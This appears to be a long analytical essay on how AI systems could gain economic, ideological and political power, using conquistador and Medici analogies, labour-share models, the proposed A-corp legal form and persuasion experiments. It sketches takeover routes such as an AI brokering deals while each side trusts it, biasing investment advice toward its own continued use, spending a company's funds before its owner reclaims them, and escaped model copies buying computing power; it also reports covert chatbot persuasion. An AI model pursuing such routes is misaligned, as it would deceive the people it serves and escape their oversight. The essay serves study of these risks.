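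The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argues in *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors* that an AI may not need godlike technology to take over. An AI would presumably start in a laboratory with little money and no army, so a common argument is that it would need such technology to become stronger than the rest of the world combined. Kokotajlo's counterexamples are Cortés, Francisco Pizarro in Peru and Afonso de Albuquerque, who seized ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal between 1506 and 1513. None of them had a technological advantage that large. Spanish guns took about two minutes to reload, and many of Cortés's men exchanged their metal armour for Aztec cloth.

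Kokotajlo models conquest as largely diplomacy. A conqueror has to persuade people to obey, partly by winning battles and partly by becoming the leader everyone expects others to accept. He can start with one small rival and use each new ally in the next fight. Kokotajlo therefore thinks an AI takeover would probably not be mainly military. He has also imagined a war between two human sides, one of which has AI advisers who are in charge by the end.

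Disease is the most serious objection to the Mexican and Peruvian cases. Smallpox reached Tenochtitlan before the siege and killed many of its defenders, along with many of Cortés's allies. Kokotajlo replies that even after losing nine-tenths of their strength, the Aztecs would have been far stronger on paper than 500 Spaniards. But an epidemic that kills generals and officials can also weaken the survivors, who no longer know whose orders to follow. Albuquerque had no help from disease, though he took harbours rather than inland empires. Kokotajlo once limited his conclusion to times of chaos, but dropped the limit after reading more history. I think the limit is worth keeping, since war debts in Florence and the struggle over the throne in Bengal also weakened the people in charge.

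Kokotajlo estimates that native allies made up 98% of Cortés's army. The Tlaxcalans had their own reasons for fighting and may have thought they were using him. This fits the diplomatic model well, but it makes "500 men conquered an empire" a misleading summary, because a small force tipped the balance between much larger ones.

Chance also matters. Kokotajlo estimates that six to twelve other parties wandered around the Americas, found little and died, and Cortés and Pizarro both nearly met the same end. He doubts that luck explains three such conquests by people from one corner of Europe within a few decades. But historians remember these men because they won, just as they remember the Medici better than the Alberti. Because these cases were chosen for their success, they show that a small group can gain great power, but we can't use them to estimate how often such attempts succeed.

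### What recurs, and where the comparison with AI fails

All four newcomers relied on organizations that other people had built. The two fastest took over a working hierarchy near its top, while the Church spent centuries building its own. Modern states have much better registries, payment systems and communications than the Aztecs or Mughals had, so whoever took control of a modern state would gain more power, and perhaps sooner.

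Three of the four were also brokers, who connected groups that could not or would not deal with each other directly. Christianity was the exception because it brought its converts together in congregations. Brokers could later disappoint their allies with little risk to themselves. For example, the Medici admitted few new men to office once they ruled Florence, and the Company removed Mir Jafar in 1760.

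An AI system could plausibly become a broker. If a pump manufacturer and its foundries all negotiated through agents from one vendor, that vendor's system would see both sides of every deal, while each company would see only its own. Each company might believe that the system favoured it. Like the new men and the nobles in Florence, the companies would have little opportunity to compare their experiences.

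The comparison is also weaker because the newcomers had bodies and either had legal standing or could claim it. Medici sons and daughters could marry into other families, and Spanish soldiers could hold a hostage. The Company's charter let it own forts and sign treaties, and the emperor could grant it the right to collect taxes because he recognized it as a party to an agreement. Cortés claimed to speak for the king of Spain. An AI would need a person or company to sign agreements for it, and that signatory might refuse or be caught.

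Shared interests may matter even more. Cortés's men had a common language and religion, and would probably die together if they lost, so they had good reason to cooperate. Nobody knows whether many copies of an AI system would have a similar reason to cooperate. The newcomers also wanted things their allies understood, such as gold, tax revenue or a good marriage, so their allies could bargain with them. People might not know what an AI wanted, or whether it wanted anything.

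An AI has some advantages over these earlier groups. It can run in thousands of places at once and exchange messages in seconds, whereas the East India Company's directors in London waited months for news from Bengal. Companies and governments are also bringing AI systems into their offices, while Florence's oligarchs took care to keep the Medici out of theirs. An AI's lack of a body, bank account and legal rights matters least when a small group uses it to seize power, because the people in that group already have all three.

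### Does Mann's theory hold up?

The four cases fit Mann's scheme fairly well, but he helped choose its terms and one of the cases. Scholars have disputed several parts of the scheme.

Wickham (1988), in *Historical Materialism, Historical Sociology*, admires the ambition of Mann's first volume but thinks Mann still wants to refute Marx, despite having stepped back from that aim. Some Marxists argue against Mann that economic and political power were so tightly joined before capitalism that separating them distorts both. Others accept the distinction but hold that economic causes come first. Mann partly agrees with his Marxist critics. He told Adereth, in *An interview with Michael Mann*, that he is "quite Marxian" in believing that ruling classes live on what they extract from the people who produce things.

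Padgett and Ansell found that the Medici's supporters and opponents in Florence were almost equally rich, with median family wealth of about 21,000 florins on each side. Yet they consider a workers' revolt and a financial crisis the ultimate causes of the change in power. Economic conflict made the old order vulnerable, and the network of personal ties determined who replaced it.

A materialist analysing AI would start with who owns the data centres and who receives the income from the machines' work, and would expect influence over beliefs and governments to follow from that. This points to a serious danger in gradual disempowerment, which is that rulers who could live on what machines produce would lose their oldest reason for keeping a population alive, healthy and reasonably content.

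Schroeder calls it contentious to treat military power as separate from political power. Mann told Adereth that he added military power as a fourth source because of his involvement in the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament. His own history gives critics some support. He describes European states up to the French Revolution as mainly military organizations, and it is hard to separate an army from a state that mostly fights wars. Bengal's history supports Mann's distinction, since the East India Company was able to defeat the nawab in 1757 but did not gain the right to tax the province until 1765.

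If Mann's critics are right that military and political power are one, the laws and elections that restrain a government should also restrain its weapons. On Mann's view, someone could gain control of automated weapons without holding office, or run the ministries without being able to command soldiers, so military and political power would each need their own safeguards. Planning for Mann's view is safer, because checking the two separately takes little extra effort if they turn out to be one.

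Schroeder reports that Mann's treatment of ideology has drawn the strongest criticism, and Mann admitted to Adereth that it was "fairly weak at first". Mann ties ideas closely to the organizations that carry them, but some ideas seem to outlast any organization. Lieven (2016) connects Xi Jinping's anti-corruption campaign with an old Chinese struggle to stop a ruling elite from becoming hereditary, a concern that has survived the fall of several dynasties. If ideas have this much force of their own, chatbots that gradually changed what people consider normal could shift power without any church or party behind them. On Mann's view, such a change would matter little until someone organized the people who had come to agree. The history of Christianity supports Mann here, but its message also had to appeal to people before there was much of an organization to join.

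In *The evolution of the sources of social power, and some extensions*, Heiskala (2016) proposes six sources instead of four. He relabels ideological power as cultural and adds *natural* and *artefactual* sources (artefactual means made by people). The appeal of this is clear in the Mexican case, where smallpox changed the balance of power although nobody organized it, and Cortés's ships and cannon mattered whoever controlled them. Applied to AI, this scheme would count electricity, chips and the models themselves as sources of power in their own right.

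Mann would leave out chips and electricity because he does not define the sources of social power as resources. In his reply to critics, *The sources of social power revisited*, Mann (2006) insists that the sources exist in real networks of people. A cannon, for example, does nothing until somebody supplies, aims and pays for it. Every artefact so far has depended on people in this way, so chips and electricity look like bottlenecks rather than additional channels of power. AI agents could eventually make Mann's definition harder to apply, because an artefact that can order its own supplies and pay its own bills is doing work that he reserved for people.

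## How could AI gain economic power?

AI could gain economic power by doing work that people now do for wages, by deciding what companies buy and build, or by controlling money and property. Any of these can happen without the others. A pump factory could replace its machinists with robots while its directors still make every decision, or keep its machinists and let an AI choose its suppliers. In each case, power depends on who can then withhold something that other people need.

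### When AI does the work

Employees have some power over a company because it cannot operate without them. They begin to lose that power when an AI can do one of their tasks well and cheaply enough for the company to prefer it. The company then hires fewer people for that task, and a strike by those who remain does less damage. Some of the money that used to pay wages goes to the owners of the AI and the machines it runs on. They can spend it on more AI and, if they can get enough chips and electricity, add machines much faster than a country can raise and train new workers.

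How far this goes depends on how easily AI can take people's place. Economists often describe this with a production function that has a constant *elasticity of substitution*:

Y = [a·K^r + (1 − a)·L^r]^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1)/σ

Here Y is output, K is the amount of AI capital, L is the amount of human labour, and a is a number between 0 and 1 that sets their relative weight. The elasticity σ (sigma) measures how readily companies switch between AI and people. If wages rise by 1% compared with the cost of AI, companies use about 2% more AI per worker when σ is 2, but only about 0.5% more when σ is 0.5. In competitive markets, a worker earns what one more worker would add to output, so workers as a group receive this share of all income:

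labour share = (1 − a)·L^r / [a·K^r + (1 − a)·L^r]

Suppose workers receive 55% of income, close to the current American figure, and owners of capital receive 45%, a ratio of 1.22. If AI capital per worker grows 100-fold, the formula multiplies this ratio by 100^(−r). With σ = 2, r is 1/2, so the ratio falls to a tenth and workers receive about 11% of income. With σ = 0.5, r is −1, so the ratio rises 100-fold and workers receive about 99%. The formula also gives output and wages.

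| Elasticity of substitution | Labour share afterwards | Output compared with before | Average wage compared with before |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 99% | 1.8 times | 3.3 times |
| 1 | 55% | 7.9 times | 7.9 times |
| 2 | 11% | 25.5 times | 5.1 times |
| Unlimited (perfect substitutes) | 1% | 45.6 times | Unchanged |

When σ, the elasticity of substitution between AI and human labor, is below 1, AI and people are complements. AI becomes so plentiful that its price collapses, while the people still needed to work with it become scarce. An AI that designed a thousand pumps a day would be of little use if a single engineer had to test every design, and that engineer could ask for a very high salary. When σ is above 1, AI replaces people faster than it gets cheaper, and its owners receive most of the income.

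The labour share is also a rough measure of what workers could achieve by refusing to work. In this model, if 1% of them stop working, output falls by 0.55% at the start, but by only 0.11% after the expansion of AI with σ = 2. If everybody stopped working, output would fall by about 80% before the expansion and by about 21% after it. With σ = 0.5, it would fall to zero both before and after. This loss of leverage isn't visible in wages, since with σ = 2 the average worker earns five times as much as before.

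The example counts all capital as AI, although most capital today is buildings, vehicles and ordinary machines. Its weakest assumption is probably that σ stays fixed, because AI developers are trying to automate the tasks that still need people.

### Does AI replace programmers or depend on them?

The best evidence so far comes from software, where companies have used AI most extensively. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They combined public records with Microsoft's data on who used AI tools, then matched each developer who adopted a tool with a similarly active developer in the same week a year earlier.

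Developers who had adopted autocomplete, interactive agents and autonomous agents made 180% more commits (saved sets of code changes), but worked on only 50% more projects and published only 30% more releases. Interactive agents alone increased lines of code by 741% and releases by 20%. From this pattern, Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of 0.25 between what AI produces at one stage and the human effort at the next, which makes the two strong complements. They also examined four app marketplaces and found moderately more new apps, but no increase in how much people used them in the first three months.

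Part of the gap between commits and releases comes from how companies have set up the tools. Eastwood explains in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* that the researchers estimated no effect of autonomous agents on releases because they cannot release software directly. A company could lift that restriction. The estimate of 0.25 describes stages of software production, so using it in the formula for a whole economy would be a mistake.

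A company can also respond to a human bottleneck by removing the humans. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer had announced in June 2025 that AI should double their output within a year. It covered 196,212 pull requests, which are proposed changes that colleagues normally review before they enter the product. Monthly pull requests per developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The study's main estimate was a 1.46-fold increase, based on comparing developers before and after they started using AI and adjusting for changes that affected everyone. Developers chose when and how much to use AI, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

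Each reviewer soon had about twice as many pull requests to handle. The share that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI reviewed rose from about 19% to about 84%. The share on which a human reviewer commented fell from about 39% to about 21%. Developers did not have to reverse a larger share of changes later, so by this coarse measure the company lost little by letting AI check AI-written work. AI had at first made human reviewers more necessary, but within months it partly replaced them. Workers whose labor is scarce are therefore protected only as long as their employer can't automate that labor or won't risk doing so.

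Older parts of a business may take longer to automate. Adopting AI increased developers' output by about 44% in codebases started since 2022 and by about 12% in older ones, though the 12% increase is too small to distinguish from zero in these data. The newer codebases also use more modern technology, so age may not be the reason for the difference.

AI developers have gone further still. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how coding agents affect the company's own research. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main results:

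| Measure | Earlier | October 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tasks of two to four human hours that agents completed unaided | 23% in March | 46% |
| Tasks of four to eight human hours that agents completed unaided | 13% in March | 35% |
| Median value of daily agent use per researcher, at list prices | About $1,500 in September | $2,400 |

The percentages are estimates, and they apply only to tasks that researchers chose to give to agents. OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed what they delegate, so better choices of task could explain some of the improvement. Success also varied with the kind of work. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded unaided in 79% of tasks that involved watching training runs for problems, but in only 25% of tasks writing the code that serves finished models to users. According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*, high-level planning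 was still a small part of what agents did.

The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) adds some evidence on how much researchers value agents. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would hypothetically give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to the best agents. Researchers still criticized the agents' judgment. They credited humans with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, a recent model, but said an agent had helped generate key insights for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

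AI still depends heavily on people to produce a finished product, but it increasingly replaces them on single tasks. The tasks that remain human keep changing, so I would not assume that an elasticity measured in 2026 will hold for long.

### Who receives the income?

No AI system has a legal claim to the income it generates. At He and colleagues' company, monthly spending on Claude Code, a programming tool sold by the AI developer Anthropic, rose from $42 to $856 per developer in nine months. OpenAI's usage, valued at list prices of $2,400 a day, would come to $600,000 over 250 working days, which a highly paid researcher might earn. OpenAI does not pay list prices for its own models, but a customer with similar usage would have to pay a provider.

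AI developers may not keep the gains from automation. Competition could force them to cut their prices, which would leave more of the money to chip makers, data centre owners or the companies that use AI, and some would reach consumers through cheaper products. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) think there is a good chance that the gains will go to the few companies that develop and own the technology. They also call this a hard economic question, because the outcome depends on conditions in many markets.

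Who wins this competition matters a great deal for a small-group seizure. If a few owners received most of the income from AI, they could buy a lot of influence, whereas the same income spread over millions of shareholders would give nobody much power. It matters less for gradual disempowerment, because people who live on wages lose bargaining power when income moves from labour to capital, whichever owners receive it. Governments that rely on taxing wages also lose revenue. This shift is the economic part of Jan Kulveit and colleagues' 2025 argument that AI could gradually disempower people.

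Neither outcome gives an AI system any power of its own. For an AI takeover, the systems would have to direct the money themselves.

### Deciding what companies buy and build

An AI can have a large effect on an economy without replacing many workers, because a few people in a company usually decide how to spend its money. Some companies, such as Lio's customers, already let an AI make small purchases without approval. The next step would be to let it make investment decisions, such as which plant to expand, which product to drop or which supplier to lend money to.

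Investment decisions affect a company for much longer than purchases do. A bad order for castings delays a pump company by a few weeks, but a new factory operates for decades. If an AI recommends a factory designed for robots, and the directors agree because it is cheaper, they also commit the company to employing few machinists in twenty years. Each such decision may be sensible, but together they can determine how much the company depends on AI. An AI with any bias towards its own continued use could act on it through these recommendations.

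Developers have tested AI managers on a small scale. In a trial called Project Vend, Anthropic and the testing company Andon Labs let a Claude model run a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in spring 2025. The model chose the stock, set prices, searched for suppliers and answered customers through a chat program, while Andon Labs' staff put the goods on the shelves. The shop lost money. The model sold metal cubes for less than they cost, gave discounts to almost anyone who asked, and told customers to pay into an account it had made up.

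Anthropic reported in December 2025 that newer models with better tools had mostly stopped losing money when running vending machines. But *Wall Street Journal* journalists persuaded the AI running a similar machine in their newsroom to give away its stock. Today's models are much more capable, so these mistakes are poor evidence of what AI could do now.

The trials also tested skill rather than power, because Anthropic could close the shop at any time and nobody needed what it sold. A more informative trial would give an AI control of the budget at a company that suppliers and employees depended on, and then have the owners try to take back control. The owners would learn how much the business had come to depend on the AI.

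### Can an AI own anything?

American law does not treat an AI system as a person, so an AI cannot own a building, sign a contract or open a bank account in its own name. But it can control assets that belong to someone else. A person can open an account and give the AI the password, or set up a company and let the AI run it. The AI can also spend cryptocurrency without a bank's approval if it has the private key, a secret number that authorizes payments. The AI's power is still delegated as long as the person can take the assets back. It would become independent only if the person lost access or died and no heir, court or bank could step in.

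Existing company law leaves some room for such arrangements. In many American states, people can register a limited liability company without disclosing its owners. Wyoming and Tennessee also recognize decentralized autonomous organizations, whose members can let software do much of the management. However, Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, requires a corporation's directors to be human.

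Arbel and colleagues propose a legal form designed for AI, the algorithmic corporation or *A-corp*. People would own it, but AI systems would run it. It could hold property, make contracts, sue and face lawsuits, all in its own name. It would work like this:

1. A person sets up the A-corp and discloses their ownership in a public registry.
2. The owner gives an AI manager a master key, which is a digital credential that lets it do anything the A-corp may lawfully do.
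3. The manager issues limited permissions to other AI agents. One might be able to look at accounts, for example, and another to spend up to $100.
4. A bank or supplier checks each agent's permission against the registry, and the transaction fails if it goes beyond that permission.
5. If an agent causes harm, investigators trace its permission back to the A-corp and the human owner.

Arbel and colleagues want this for two reasons. First, a victim needs to find a responsible person, which is difficult when thousands of copies of several companies' models have worked on the same task and some no longer exist. Second, a court cannot usefully fine an AI that has nothing to lose. An A-corp that has to pay damages has less money for computing, so the AI that runs it would have a reason to obey the law whatever its goals. They expect an escaped copy of a model to have trouble buying computing power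 because sellers would prefer customers they can sue.

This would work only if most agents used the system. Some buyers and sellers would rather not know who they are dealing with, and a pedestrian cannot choose which AI is driving the approaching car. Arbel and colleagues therefore want the law to eventually require AI agents that act in public to be registered, and businesses that deal with them to check their credentials.

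### Objections to the A-corp, and bills against it

One objection to A-corps is that they would give AI a legal way to accumulate wealth. Arbel and colleagues reply that the gains from automation have to go somewhere, and that governments could tax A-corps and share out the proceeds. Voters could also keep AI out of critical sectors. This reply is reasonable for the near future, but it depends on humans keeping control of politics after they have lost control of much of the economy.

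They also expect A-corps that profit from trade to help stop any A-corp that turns against people. This is less convincing if most A-corps run on the same few models. Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank points out that a single defect in a shared model could cause harm across many AI entities at once (abstract reproduced in Legal Theory Blog, *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities*, 2026). The A-corps expected to help might then be failing in the same way.

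Zucca also sees a problem with limited liability, under which owners can lose only what they have invested. AI entities cost almost nothing to create, so an owner could divide a risky business among hundreds of them and put very little money in each. Victims could then identify the registered owner but recover little money. Arbel and colleagues favour limited liability because it would encourage people to register, though they would accept stricter rules if experience showed they were needed.

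Formally, an A-corp has only delegated power, because its owner can take out the money and close it, but an AI with the master key might spend the money first. Arbel and colleagues also suggest that the owner of a successful A-corp might let its AI use some of the assets for the AI's own goals, as a kind of salary. The AI would then receive some of the income itself.

In *The Rights Monster*, Hoel and Aguirre (2026) argue that granting AI personhood, including in the form of what they call machine corporations, would be disastrous. They recommend that natural persons stay in control. They also recommend registration, and on that point they are closer to Arbel and colleagues than their conclusions suggest.

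Some state legislators want to rule out legal personhood for AI in advance. Ohio's House Bill 469 would declare that AI systems are not sentient and cannot be legal persons. It would also prevent them from owning property, leading a business or bearing liability, as Strohacker explains in *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis* (2025). Route Fifty's *What’s in Ohio’s proposal banning AI personhood* (2025) reports that the bill's sponsor, Thad Claggett, wants courts to hold a human responsible rather than let someone hide behind a machine. He introduced the bill in September 2025, and a House committee heard testimony on it that autumn, according to FastDemocracy's *Declare A.I. systems nonsentient; prohibit legal personhood* (2025). In *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* (2026), James reports that Kentucky state representative Adrielle Camuel has proposed a similar law, which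 would prevent people from using AI as a shield from criminal liability.

A bill that banned AI ownership would not by itself stop an A-corp, because the corporation would own the property, but Ohio's ban on AI leadership probably would. Neither ban would affect a human chief executive who signs whatever an AI recommends. Nor would either do much to stop a small group of people from seizing power, since its members can already own property.

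### What AI would still need

Most production involves physical work. An AI can design a pump and order the castings, but people still pour the metal, machine the parts and drive the trucks. Even in Project Vend, people had to fill the shelves. An AI with money could hire people for this work, so the need for human labor would not stop it from acting. But it would depend on workers who could quit or strike, at least until robots could do the same jobs at a similar price. Meanwhile, cheap AI designs could make skilled machinists more valuable.

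Liability gives companies a reason to keep people in charge. If a hospital pump fails because an AI purchasing agent chose weak castings, the injured patients will sue someone with money. The manufacturer's directors know that may be their company, so they have good reason to have an engineer approve the supplier. This protection is weaker when the owner has little to lose, as in Zucca's example, or when the engineer approves hundreds of choices a day without reading them.

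An AI's wealth would also depend on property law. A company's claim to a factory is worth something because registries record it and courts enforce it. An AI that controlled a billion dollars through ordinary companies could lose all of it to a court order. Cryptocurrency is harder to seize, but land, factories and data centres are easy to find. An AI that wanted to keep its wealth would need judges and governments to accept its claim, or at least not to challenge it.

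Finally, people have to want what AI produces. Demirer and colleagues found that an increase in new apps did not lead to more use of new apps. They could not tell whether the additional apps were poor or people had not discovered them yet. Business customers are also cautious, as Lio's were at first. An AI working for an established company can rely on the company's reputation, but an AI doing business on its own behalf would have to earn customers' trust or gain it through persuasion.

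## How could AI gain power over beliefs and values?

An AI could influence what people believe by arguing with them, choosing what they see, giving them advice and company, or producing a large share of their news and entertainment. Each of these might build what Mann calls a transcendent ideology, which unites converts from many groups, or an immanent one, which strengthens an existing group. But a chatbot could change the minds of a million people without building either kind, because those people might never find out about one another.

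### How well does AI persuade?

Most of the evidence comes from survey experiments. Researchers pay people to rate their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, chat with an AI instructed to persuade them, then rate the statement again. The effect is the difference, in percentage points, between their average final rating and that of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

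The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, helped run the largest of these experiments. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. The average setup moved people's views by 9.4 points. Talking to a model was 41% to 52% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message the same model wrote.

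A model's persuasiveness depended mostly on how developers had trained and instructed it. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart in persuasiveness, whereas using ten times more computing power in the initial training would add only an estimated 1.6 points. Models told to use facts and evidence were 27% more persuasive than models told only to be persuasive. Tailoring the argument to the individual, a common fear, added less than half a point.

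The extra claims were often wrong. When the newer GPT-4o was told to use information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. But false claims do not seem to have persuaded people better than true ones. Telling one model to make things up increased its errors without making it more persuasive, so the errors may be a by-product of making so many claims.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) then compared AI with skilled people in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 participants. The random laypeople among the human persuaders could win £10, and the others could win prizes of up to £1,000.

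| Human persuaders | Preparation or experience | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 132 random laypeople | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a tournament of 1,154 laypeople | About 3 hours of practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | About 10,000 career conversations each | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters, including 4 world champions | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
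| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | Another 8 hours studying the AI that beat them | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Even the best human persuader, a coached debater, was 4 points behind the average AI. The AI's advantage came largely from speed. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Typing also suits an AI better than it suits a canvasser, so the gap might be smaller if the canvasser spoke to people in person. Participants were poor at noticing errors, and those who were given more false claims were hardly more likely to think their partner had lied.

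Most of the effect fades. In the 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In the comparison with experts, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, and the human persuaders' effect fell from 7.3 points to a level indistinguishable from zero.

AI can win converts across political divides, as a transcendent ideology must. Among people who initially opposed a statement, 48% of those who talked to AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to a human. But these converts did not become a group, and many of them had probably drifted back to their old views within a year.

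### Persuasion in ordinary use

The people in these experiments had agreed to discuss politics for money. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested whether a chatbot could persuade people who had not agreed to discuss politics. They built a chatbot and paid 3,160 registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it for everyday tasks. After four weeks, they instructed the chatbot to argue discreetly against some users' views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the topic came up naturally.

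Eight weeks of this moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers vary), an effect barely distinguishable from zero. A single, openly persuasive conversation moved another group's opinion by 0.36 standard deviations. In a vote on paying everyone $1,500 a month, these effects would amount to about 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively.

The discreet chatbot had few chances to bring up basic income. It did so in only 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the users it was trying to persuade never encountered the subject. When it did raise the subject, it wrote a median of 54 words about it, compared with 212 in the open conversation. Users whose habits gave it more chances encountered its arguments more than twice as often as those who gave it the fewest, but their views did not shift any further.

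Velez and colleagues chose an issue on which few Americans have firm views, so a hidden campaign about abortion or immigration would probably achieve even less. But they also told the chatbot to be restrained and did not train it to persuade. A company that removed the restraint and trained its chatbot to persuade could probably get a larger effect, though users and outside auditors would be more likely to notice.

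### Choosing what people see

The same experiment offers some evidence on how a platform can influence what people talk about. After five weeks, the chatbot had brought up basic income with a third of the users it was trying to persuade. Velez and colleagues then added an economic story to every user's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page. Over the remaining three weeks, the share almost doubled, to 60%. They estimate that reaching 60% would otherwise have taken another 11 weeks.

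A chatbot that steers people by choosing what to talk about is harder to detect than one that argues for a side. A chatbot asked about high rents could begin with landlords, planning rules or immigration, and everything it said could be accurate. People are more likely to notice clumsy steering, as they soon did in May 2025 when Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments.

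This kind of power belongs mainly to the companies that run the AI systems. In their comparison of AI with experts, Hackenburg and colleagues point out that even if every campaign had equal access to the models, AI developers could tilt a political contest by deciding which positions the models will argue for.

By selecting what people see, AI could build either of Mann's kinds of ideological power, depending on the product. A social media feed can connect strangers who share a grievance, which helps a new movement form, or it can show members of an existing group more of one another's posts. A chatbot answers each person separately, so it may change what millions of people consider important without putting them in touch with one another.

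### Advice and companionship

Someone who asks a chatbot every evening how to handle a failing marriage already gives it the attention that Velez and colleagues' chatbot lacked. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025 for signs that such reliance harms people's judgment.

Researchers call a person *situationally disempowered* to the extent that the person's beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments are not authentically their own, or their actions conflict with their values. They could rarely tell from a transcript what someone truly values, so they mostly measured the potential for each problem. For example, a chatbot might confirm a user's belief in a government plot, decide whether the user is a good person, or write every message the user sends to a partner.

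Severe cases were rare. About one conversation in 1,300 had severe potential to distort the user's view of reality. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such cases daily. Severe potential for each of the other two kinds was rarer, but still appeared in more than one conversation in 10,000. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1% of those about software. There were also signs of actual harm. In 0.048% of conversations, users seemed to have adopted a false belief, and in 0.018% they had acted against their values, for instance by sending a message the AI had drafted and then regretting it.

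The trend is less certain. Sharma and colleagues examined over 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment rose, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. People who rate conversations are not typical users, and over the year they may have changed or become more willing to discuss personal problems. Users also gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average, which is worrying because developers use such ratings in training. However, a model that Anthropic uses to score answers during training did not strongly favour or discourage disempowering answers.

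Users who were strongly attached to Claude most often treated it as a substitute therapist, and next most often as a romantic partner. Some people called it "Master" and asked its permission for everyday decisions. In Mann's terms, this is intensive power because it involves deep commitment, but Anthropic can change or withdraw the model at any time.

Users who are attached to an AI model can make it harder for a company to withdraw it. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with a newer model in August 2025, many users protested, some as if they had lost a friend, and the company restored it for paying customers within days. OpenAI still removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026. Protesters had delayed the removal by a few months, even though GPT-4o had not organized the protest and they had little in common besides their attachment to it.

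### Groups around chatbots, and among agents

A movement takes more than individual users who believe that a chatbot has confirmed a divine calling, as some in Sharma and colleagues' data did. In 2025, some ChatGPT users began to share mystical texts that their chatbots had written, often about spirals and awakening, along with prompts that could bring out a similar persona in other people's chatbots. Because these users were in contact with each other and recruited strangers, they came closer to transcendent power than anything in the persuasion experiments. But they do not seem to have acquired much money or any lasting leadership.

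AI agents produced something similar in early 2026, when agents on Moltbook, a discussion site built for them, posted scriptures for a mock religion called Crustafarianism within days of the site's launch. People could tell their agents what to post, so it is unclear how much the agents did on their own. A belief system among agents would matter if it changed what they bought, reported or refused to do. It might then serve as a form of immanent morale, giving copies of an AI the kind of common cause that held Cortés's soldiers together.

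### AI-made culture and the 2026 midterms

AI can also influence culture through the sheer volume of what it produces. Election advertising is one of the few areas where anyone has tried to measure this. Deck (2026) reports in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* that this spending was more than 3,000 times what campaigns spent on such ads in 2024, and that groups affiliated with the Republican Party were behind 90% of the ads.

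The count of AI-generated political ads is probably too low. The Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) says researchers searched for disclaimers, followed news reports and looked for AI visuals themselves. They had found 33 such ads by May and 164 by early September. *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (Greenwood, 2026) reports a total of 220 in October. *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that more than 70% of AI campaign videos carried no disclosure, so researchers could easily miss an ad that looked ordinary.

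Javaid (2026) reports in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* that the ads did not sway voters. Republicans did badly, and James Talarico, one of the candidates most often shown in deepfakes (realistic fake videos), won the Senate race in Texas. An election result can't prove that the ads had no effect, since Republicans might have lost by more without them. But large effects would be surprising, because political advertising usually has small effects. The parties used AI to make political ads, which they already made without it, so this case fits immanent power better than transcendent power.

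AI may also be replacing some local journalism. Deck quotes an investigation by the news outlet Billy Penn into whether bots were running several sites that covered Philadelphia and New Jersey news. On one site, at least three journalists had author pages with stories they had not written and photographs of other people. Readers of such a site may have no other source of news about their town council, so errors or omissions could matter more there than in a campaign ad.

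### Does disempowerment begin with culture?

Sahoo (2026) argues in *Memetic Capture* that culture is "the entry point of the disempowerment spiral". In memetic capture, AI gradually displaces people from producing, selecting, passing on and contesting culture, until culture no longer mainly serves them and they can no longer recognize this. Culture shapes what people want, so if AI changed their wants, they might not feel that they had lost anything, whereas they notice when they lose a job or their vote stops counting. Sahoo expects distorted values to lead to bad politics, bad politics to weak regulation of the economy, and weak regulation to more AI.

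Sharma and colleagues' data partly support the idea that people don't notice when their beliefs change. Most users who had adopted a false belief went on believing it, and they rated those conversations better than average. Users who had acted against their own values were more likely to express regret. So people may not notice a change in their beliefs until it leads them to do something they dislike.

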